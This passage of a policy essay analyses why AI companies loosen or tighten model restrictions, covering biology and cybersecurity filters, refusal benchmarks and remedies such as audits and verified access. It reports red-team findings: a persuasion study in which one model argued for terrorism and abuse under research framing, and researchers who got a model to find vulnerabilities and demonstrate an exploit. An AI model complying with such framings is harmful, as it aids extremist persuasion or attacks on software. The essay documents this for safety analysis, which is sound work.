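The August model's score on sexual content also fell by 5.6 points on the general test, which was statistically significant. On a separate test of the stricter rules for teenagers, its score rose from 96.2% to 97.1%, which was not. Both results are consistent with OpenAI's statement in 2025 that it wanted adults to have more freedom and teenagers more protection. Not every adult got the looser model, however. GPT-5.6 Luna, apparently the new default for people who don't pay, scored 97.4% on the general test.

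### The August change to Fable 5's biology filter

Outside testers measured how broad Claude Fable 5's filters were at its launch in June 2026. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions.

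In August Anthropic replaced the filter with one that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had rewritten the rules used to train the filter, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little.

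The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) calls the change a loosening, but also "a rewrite, not a removal". Both descriptions are reasonable. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology, and by that standard every additional answer is a loosening. But the filter is meant to prevent help with biological weapons, and if Fable 5 gives no more help of that kind than before, the filter has become more accurate.

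Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful material and on research that could be used for good or harm. The word "generally" doesn't specify how much of this the filter misses. Suppose the old filter caught 100,000 biology requests a month, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the new one catches 15,000. If those 15,000 include all 1,000 dangerous requests, the model answers 85,000 more requests, all harmless. If they include only 900, then 100 of the additional requests it answers are dangerous. Anthropic could truthfully report an 85% cut in requests caught in both cases.

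Anthropic also moved the filter's boundary closer to the dangerous material, which reduced the safety margin. A filter with a smaller margin can catch every dangerous question asked openly and still give less protection against disguised ones. Anthropic says it requires its classifiers to resist attempts to disguise requests, but it didn't publish a comparison of the old and new filters.

Independent testers would need to try the same dangerous requests on both filters, some openly and some in disguise, and count how many got through each to settle the question. Only Anthropic could arrange this, because the public can no longer use the old filter. US government researchers set a precedent in cybersecurity when they tested both the old and new safeguards after the June order that suspended Fable 5.

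Experts could also review a random sample of the requests that only the new filter lets through, though finding nothing dangerous would rule out only a large loosening. If they checked 3,000 requests and found none that were dangerous, the true share could still be as high as about 0.1%, by the statistical rule of three. Among 85,000 newly answered requests a month, that would be up to 85 dangerous ones.

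Not every outside safety test would help. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), biosecurity researchers tested an OpenAI model with the company's biology filters off. This was a sensible way to find out what the model could do, but the results don't show how well the filters work.

### Loosening as part of the plan

Anthropic may have loosened the biology filter because it had always planned to. Days after the launch, Understanding AI reported that the company was already working to reduce false positives. A company that isn't sure where the danger lies can reasonably start with a filter that is too broad and narrow it as it learns. Its early mistakes then inconvenience users, whereas a filter that started too narrow might let someone get help building a weapon. A company that works this way will loosen its filters more often than it tightens them, even if nobody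 complains.

If planning explains the loosening, we would expect the company to announce its intention to loosen beforehand, keep the number of missed dangerous requests steady, stop once most of the remaining blocks are ones it wants, and start with a broad filter again when it releases a more dangerous model. If pressure explains it, we would expect the company to loosen fastest where complaints are loudest and to continue even when this means answering more dangerous requests. Anthropic did announce its intention, and Fable 5 started with a broader filter than earlier models. The number of missed requests would be the most informative evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

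The two explanations can both be true. Competition may have made Anthropic less willing to hold Fable 5 back until a better filter was ready, in which case pressure influenced the plan. Complaints can also affect how far the company narrows the filter, since a plan to narrow it doesn't determine when to stop.

Planning explains GPT-5.3 less well, because OpenAI presented the reduction in refusals as a response to feedback about GPT-5.2 and did not describe GPT-5.2's caution as temporary. The weaker results on sexual content and self-harm look more like side effects than part of a plan or a concession to users.

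### A repeated test of harmful persuasion

Few honest customers need a model that can argue for terrorism, so complaints should do little to loosen the restriction on doing so. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) examines how this restriction changed over about six months. The researchers work with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation that first ran the test in August 2025.

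In the test, researchers instruct a model to persuade someone of a statement, then show it a message giving that person's view. The statements range from harmless ones, such as that cake is better than pie, to support for terrorism, torture, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. The researchers count how often the model tries to persuade, whether or not its arguments would convince a real person. In the first round, the leading models nearly always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but even the most cautious one tried to persuade people of clearly harmful statements in about a quarter of cases.

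When Kowal and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade anyone of the clearly harmful statements. They also refused 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, which earlier versions had almost never refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, complied with almost all of the clearly harmful requests, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

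The instructions had described the exercise as a research study and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Removing those sentences lowered Gemini 3 Pro's compliance, but only to 75%. The amount of reasoning made a bigger difference. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time when it reasoned little and about 25% when it reasoned at length, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting. Google's own safety report also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models.

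Competition doesn't explain these results well. All three companies compete for many of the same customers, yet two tightened the restriction and one loosened it. It is also hard to see how Google would have gained from the change. The compliance rate of Gemini Pro models had gone up and down between releases over the previous year, with no overall trend, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that restrictions can change by accident when a company retrains a model without testing for the restricted behaviour. The drift-and-shock model leaves out such accidents, which could loosen or tighten restrictions.

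OpenAI and Anthropic may have tightened their models because FAR.AI had published the earlier results, though the second test doesn't show this. Either way, both companies became stricter on a subject where hardly any legitimate user would notice, so the result is compatible with the argument about pressure, which predicts loosening mainly where restrictions get in the way of people who complain.

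### How public reports distort the count

Companies advertise some changes and say little about others. In March, OpenAI presented GPT-5.3's fewer refusals as a product improvement. The May update to GPT-5.5 made the model much stricter about sexual content, but Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* describes release notes about more natural, better-paced answers. The June update came with a large improvement on self-harm, but the summary in Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) covers topics such as following complex instructions and shopping results. A count of announced changes would therefore include the March loosening but miss both tightenings.

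News coverage has a different bias, towards large tightenings with an identifiable cause, because journalists report lawsuits, government orders and new rules for teenagers. A small loosening may appear only as a lower score in a system card. A count based on news stories would therefore include too few of the small, frequent changes that make up drift.

Counts also depend on which companies publish results. OpenAI's loosenings on sexual content are known because it published its scores, including the bad ones. Meta published no rate of harmful answers for its AI characters, so there is no comparable record for them. Comparing companies by their known loosenings would make the ones that disclose most look worse.

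Some changes are also neither a loosening nor a tightening. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, someone who saw only the decline in refusals would wrongly count the change as a loosening.

### Judging the four claims

The claim that pressure favours loosening is well supported for tone and everyday refusals. Users notice a preachy answer at once, OpenAI says it changed GPT-5.3 because of their complaints, and hardly anyone campaigns for more disclaimers. The claim is weaker for adult content, where advisers, employees and investors defeated a popular proposal to loosen the restrictions. For dangerous capabilities, the claim fits biology, because researchers complain about the filter and no victims speak up in favour of the filter. It doesn't fit cybersecurity as of June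 2026, when the US government pushed harder for tightening than any group of users did for loosening.

It is much less certain that companies loosen restrictions more often than they tighten them. OpenAI's scores on sexual content fell in three of four updates, but its scores across all categories rose about as often as they fell. Anthropic has been narrowing its biology filter since June, as it said it would. Nobody has an unbiased count for the industry. That would require running the same tests on every version of every major model, including those released without announcement.

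Most of the available evidence is against the claim that the overall level of restriction is falling, at least for the most dangerous subjects. Fable 5 started with stricter filters than its predecessors. In the RefusalBench test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused more biology requests than Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's scores on violent and non-violent illicit behaviour were higher in August 2026 than in March. Gemini's results on persuasion are the clearest exception. ChatGPT's tone has probably become less restricted, since OpenAI has repeatedly promised fewer warnings and a friendlier manner, but there is no long series of measurements to confirm this. The ban on erotica remains, and the August model's score on adult content was slightly higher than in March.

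Whether restrictions end up too loose depends on how much harm the extra answers they allow do. Mistakes in tone usually do little harm, although flattery and emotional dependence can seriously hurt some people. Adult content does little harm to most adults, provided the company can keep minors out. There is no good evidence that companies have become too permissive in either area as a whole.

The same question is harder to answer for biology. In the invented example of the August filter, the model answered 84,900 more harmless requests and 100 more dangerous ones. The change was right if a dangerous answer does less than 849 times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback. That threshold is low for an answer that might help cause an epidemic, even if most dangerous requests never lead to an attack. If the new filter missed only one more dangerous request, the threshold would be about 85,000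 times. Even when a filter becomes stricter, total harm can rise if the model becomes more capable, because each missed request then does more harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, set new records on three of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. Without knowing how many dangerous requests get through, outsiders can't tell whether these filters are too loose.

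## What could offset the pressure to loosen

Some remedies could weaken the pressure to loosen restrictions by reducing the number of people with a reason to complain. Others could balance that pressure by giving weight to harms that nobody complains about.

### Verified access for professionals

Some requests look the same whether a doctor or an attacker sends them. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why its biology filter blocks legitimate work. A filter that checks only the request has to treat the doctor and the attacker alike. Verified access adds information about who is asking.

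Under Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, vetted professionals use Claude Mythos with biology safeguards designed for research, while all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a parallel Cyber Verification Program for security teams. In 2025, before either program began, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and protected its information. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI admits there that its standard safeguards can cause researchers "high friction".

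NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a more general system in which developers rate each tool's risk and check users according to that rating. NTI argues that access through a developer's own interface, with suitable oversight, can let more people use a tool responsibly.

Verified access weakens the first two forces, the concentrated burden on a few users and the complaints of vocal heavy users. It also gives professionals less reason to move to a rival. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2,000 requests a month, and 1,500 of them come from 50 laboratories. Giving those laboratories verified access would remove three-quarters of the wrongful blocks, and probably more of the complaints, without changing the filter for anyone else.

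There is little evidence yet of how well this works. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology. By September it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for the newest model. None of these announcements gives the number of applicants, the share accepted or the waiting time, so it is unclear how many complainants the programme has satisfied.

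A vetted laboratory can also employ a dangerous person or lose its password to one, so the AI company has to monitor what verified users do. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default for this purpose. Some customers object to that, and Anthropic is introducing a system that runs automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Under that system, the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but it is a weak check if the person misusing the model helps to run the laboratory.

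The pressure may also shift from the filter to decisions about who gets access. Rejected applicants can complain, but nobody complains when the company admits someone it should have turned away. Commercial interests can distort these decisions too. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, says that Anthropic intends to run its own drug programmes. It may therefore have to decide whether biotechnology firms with competing projects get its best model.

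### More accurate filters

A filter that blocks fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones weakens four of the five forces. Users have less to complain about, the usage figures improve and rivals have less to offer. The fifth force is unchanged, because prevented harm is still invisible. It is hard to prove, however, that the filter has become more accurate and not just looser.

Anthropic's September update shows how easily more accurate safeguards can be confused with looser rules. The company reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session among users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from more accurate safeguards, but Anthropic had also changed its rules to let Fable 5.1 search software for vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. Blocking a request for such a search in July counted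 as correct under the old rules but would count as a false positive under the new ones.

The change also partly reversed the tightening of June. A report from researchers at Amazon had prompted the US government's export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic openly allowed the identification of vulnerabilities. It had good arguments for this, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and defenders need to find them too. It also commissioned two outside organisations to test the new safeguards and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Still, a reader who saw only the 60% figure would not know that a permission had changed.

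A company can use a better filter to block fewer harmless requests, to miss fewer harmful ones, or to do some of each. Pressure can influence that choice even when no restriction is loosened. Anthropic described the improvements in its August biology filter update and its September cybersecurity update as fewer interruptions for users, but gave no figure for harmful requests missed in either case. If a company published both error rates for each update, readers could see how it had divided the gain.

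### Tests that can stop a launch

Usage figures have the most influence when a company is deciding whether to release an update. In 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for flattery, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

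It is hard to find out whether OpenAI has kept the central promise. If it has stopped a launch because testers disliked a model's manner, the public never used that model, so the remedy is as hard to see as the harms it prevents. The most relevant case on record is the GPT-5.3 Instant release of March 2026. The model scored worse than its predecessor on self-harm and sexual content, and OpenAI released it anyway. This was not clearly a breach, because the promise didn't say how large a decline should stop a launch, and OpenAI had a live test that showed no increase in bad answers about self-harm.

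The promise to communicate is easier to check, and the record is mixed. OpenAI published GPT-5.3's weaker scores in its system card. But when a May 2026 update made ChatGPT's model much stricter about sexual content, the release notes were about style and pacing, according to Thurrott.

A launch test should also compare each model with a fixed earlier version, as well as with its predecessor, to prevent small declines from adding up. If a model fails only when it scores more than 1 point below its predecessor, ten models in a row could each score 0.9 points lower and all pass, leaving the last one 9 points below the starting level. The company should set the limits before it sees the usage figures, because a team that already knows users love a model will find reasons to excuse a bad score. A rise in wrongful refusals should also be able to block a launch, because if only harmful answers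 can do so, the tests will favour models that refuse too much.

### Measuring benefit over months

OpenAI releases updates too often to run a long test of each one. A company could instead keep a small random group of users on an older version for six months while everyone else gets each update. Comparing the two groups would show the combined effect of several updates, which matters more for gradual loosening than the effect of any single one. The company could ask both groups whether the chatbot had helped them do what they wanted, and whether they were spending less time with friends.

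If 10% of one group and 10.5% of the other reported seeing less of their friends, the company would need about 58,000 answers from each group to detect the difference reliably. If one person in ten replied to the survey, it would have to ask 580,000 people in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but a small company doesn't. People who are struggling may be less likely to reply, or may have stopped using the product, so the company should try to follow up with those who leave.

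Such a measure affects only the third force, because it replaces a poor usage figure with a better one. It would help in judging restrictions on flattery or companionship, but not restrictions that protect people outside the conversation.

### Public safety reports

Regular public reports could make some harms visible to people who would defend a restriction if they knew what it did. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, as Engadget reported when the company announced its limits on weapons information. The fixed schedule is itself useful because it can draw attention back to a problem when there has been no recent disaster. Interest in floodwalls, for example, faded within two years of Hurricane Katrina.

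OpenAI already publishes some figures. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Its detection system therefore finds a great deal, but the number would rise if abuse became more common, detection improved or ChatGPT gained users, and it doesn't include what the system missed. OpenAI also has a Safety Evaluations Hub, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes as a running record of how often its models make things up, produce harmful content or give way to jailbreaks. That is closer to what readers would need to notice drift between major launches.

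To counter the pressure to loosen, the new report would have to give rates as well as totals, estimate how many harmful requests got through, and keep its definitions the same across editions. It should also list wrongful refusals, because a report that contained only harms would strengthen the case for tightening even if the rules were already too strict.

Readers may also doubt a company's reports of possible misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found cases in which its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons. Reuters reported that the claim "met some skepticism", as one would expect from Gailmard and Patty's model. Letting outsiders examine the cases could make such claims more credible, although companies can't publish most cases without exposing users or teaching attackers.

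### Legal liability

Liability can counter the first force by making the company pay for a victim's loss, which gives it a reason to avoid harms that its users never complain about. The strength of that reason depends on how often someone traces the harm to the company.

Suppose an injury costs its victim $1 million and people trace one injury in 20 to the model. If courts award only the victim's loss, the company pays an average of $50,000 for each injury it helps to cause, so it will take too little care. To make it bear the full cost, courts would have to award $20 million in each traced case. If people trace only one injury in 20,000, courts would have to award $20 billion, which no court would do. Liability can therefore do much more to prevent suicides after long, saved conversations, which are easier to trace to the model, than to prevent fraud. Liability also deters catastrophes only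 weakly, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

The families' lawsuits against OpenAI are the best evidence that liability changes restrictions, since the company introduced its limits for teenagers soon after the first suit. But someone harmed by a model's answer may have a legal claim, while someone the model wrongly refused usually has none. A company that fears only lawsuits will therefore refuse too many requests, much as doctors who fear being sued order unnecessary tests. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by limiting damages for companies that can document that they followed an approved standard.

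Public officials can also obtain binding promises before anyone is harmed. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that watches OpenAI's restructuring, says that state attorneys general secured commitments covering the company's safety decisions, such as how soon to resume training a model after a dangerous incident. The group says OpenAI's non-profit parent keeps full control over these decisions, but it sees early signs that the parent isn't exercising enough oversight. If the group is right, officials will have to keep checking that OpenAI follows the commitments after the public has lost interest.

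### Audits and the law in late 2026

An independent auditor could examine evidence that outsiders lack, such as how many dangerous requests a new filter misses. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of the model to assess risks such as autonomous action, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. Outside evidence would be most useful for these risks, because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence in assessing them and was less confident in its conclusion than before.

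Companies often choose and pay the auditors who test their models, so the auditors may hesitate to displease them. A law that let a regulator choose the auditor, or at least required companies to publish the full findings, would reduce that problem.

Existing laws offset only some of this pressure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't cover most everyday restrictions, so a company can loosen its rules on flattery or sexual content without breaking it. The law may also change. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for updates to SB 53 that the company says would strengthen it.

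The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It also has rules on marking AI-generated content. In July 2026 Anthropic and 190 others, including several major AI companies, signed a code of practice on these marking rules, and Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in the text its new models write. The number of signatories shows that a common rule can bind competitors. But this rule was easy to accept, since the watermark, according to Anthropic, has no practical effect on the quality of Claude's answers. Companies would put up more resistance to a rule that required them all to turn customers away.

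### Common standards for rivals

A common standard weakens the fourth force if it removes what a company gains by loosening first. In the two-company game, a company gains 2 if it loosens alone and 1 if it loosens after its rival. If both companies accepted a standard with a fine of 8 for breaking it, the fine would be larger than either gain.

If auditors catch one breach in ten, the expected fine is 0.8 and both companies still loosen. If they catch three in ten, it is 2.4 and both stay strict. If they catch between one in eight and one in four, one company loosens and the other doesn't. A standard would therefore need enormous fines if nobody audited compliance, and audits that carried no penalty would have to rely on embarrassment to deter companies.

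Anthropic has proposed a shared security and evaluation standard for the companies with the most advanced models. It would be voluntary at first, though the company says strong regulation should eventually apply the same rules to all of them. Until then, a firm that refuses to join could attract users the others turn away. A standard also can't add restrictions to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

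Uniform rules also make unnecessary restrictions harder to identify. Economists could check the effect of the 1962 American drug law by comparing the United States with Britain, which had different rules. If every AI company used the same filter, there would be no company with looser rules to compare against. A standard could avoid this by setting a minimum only for severe risks and leaving companies free to differ on the rest.

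### The same evidence for a loosening as for a tightening

Companies could also adopt an equal-evidence rule, under which anyone who proposes to loosen or tighten a restriction has to answer the same questions in writing. How many harmless requests, and how many harmful ones, will the model newly answer or refuse? How serious is each mistake, and whom does it harm? What result would lead the company to reverse the change, and when will it check?

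Suppose a company's filter blocks 50,000 requests a month for sample scam messages. Complaints come from firms that train their staff to recognise fraud, and a product manager proposes letting the model answer any request that mentions training. The evidence for such a change would usually be the complaints and a forecast of happier customers, with no objections from fraud victims.

Under the rule, reviewers read 1,000 of the blocked requests, chosen at random. They judge 940 to be harmless and 60 to come from likely fraudsters. They then test the proposed rule on the same sample without sending any answers. It would let through 800 of the harmless requests, but also 40 of the harmful ones, because some fraudsters also claim to be running a training course. They also test an alternative that answers only companies with a verified identity, which would let through 500 harmless requests and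 1 harmful one.

The company values an answer to a harmless request at $1. It estimates that one in 50 harmful answers leads to a fraud that costs victims $2,000, an average of $40 per harmful answer.

| Monthly effect | Answer anyone who mentions training | Answer verified companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests newly answered | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Harmful requests newly answered | 2,000 | 50 |
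| Gain to users | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Loss to fraud victims | $80,000 | $2,000 |
| Net effect | −$40,000 | +$23,000 |

The company should reject the manager's proposal and adopt the alternative. It would reach the same view of the proposal if the model already answered anyone who mentioned training, because blocking those requests would save victims $80,000 and cost users $40,000.

The rule acts mainly on the fifth force, because somebody has to estimate the harm that nobody reports. It also reduces the advantage of vocal users, whose complaints become one entry among several. The rule's weak point here is the guess that one harmful answer in 50 leads to a fraud. If the true figure is below one in 100, the manager's proposal does more good than harm. A written form at least lets a colleague see that the decision depends on this guess and challenge it. The sample is also weak, because more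 fraudsters will mention training once they learn that it works, so the company needs to check again after the change.

A form that managers fill in when they propose a change wouldn't cover unintended changes. OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended GPT-5.3 to become looser about sexual content, so no manager would have filled one in. The company would have to require the same written case whenever tests show that a new model is markedly looser or stricter than the last one.

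The rule can also look equal but be unfair in practice, because the company sees evidence of wrongful refusals every day and has almost none about rare disasters. If it demands proof before any change, whatever restriction is already in place will stay, including one that was too strict from the start. The company should instead ask for the best available estimate and a statement of its uncertainty. In biology, that will often be the written judgement of several experts.

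### Expiry dates and appeals

Most of these remedies would make loosening harder, which is a mistake when a rule is already too strict. Fable 5's first biology filter blocked schoolwork and questions about laboratory results. If Anthropic had needed conclusive evidence before narrowing it, people would have kept getting weaker answers to harmless questions about their own health.

An expiry date means that those who want to keep a restriction have to justify it. This suits emergency rules, which a company may have to introduce before it has time to collect evidence. A company that added ten temporary restrictions a year and never reviewed them would have 50 after five years. If each one lapsed after a year unless somebody made a written case for renewing it, and the company renewed half each time, the number would level off at about 20. The stricter cybersecurity filter that Anthropic introduced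 after the government's order would have been a good candidate for an expiry date.

An expiry date favours loosening when a restriction has no defenders, as in fraud and much of biology, because the people it protects won't take part in the review. For irreversible dangers, the expiry date should therefore force a decision without automatically ending the restriction. Permissions need expiry dates too. A company that lets a model answer certain chemistry questions because the model knows little chemistry should reconsider when it releases a more capable one.

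Appeals correct individual mistakes without changing the rule for everyone. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered something similar, telling applicants that projects likely to trigger the company's biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Appeals also reach people whom verified access leaves out, such as a scientist at a tiny charity or an independent researcher. However, reviewing them takes staff time. At ten minutes each, 2,000 appeals a month take about 333 hours, so the company might limit appeals to people whom a filter blocks repeatedly.

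Only people who were refused will appeal, so appeals by themselves add to the pressure to loosen. Companies can balance them by paying people to find harmful requests that get through. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a bounty programme for flaws in its classifiers, which gives outsiders a financial reason to find such failures before anyone is hurt. A company could also compare the results of appeals and bounties to diagnose a filter. If reviewers grant most appeals and testers collect few bounties, the filter is probably too strict. If reviewers grant most appeals and testers also collect many bounties, the filter is inaccurate, and loosening or tightening it would only exchange one kind of mistake for the other.
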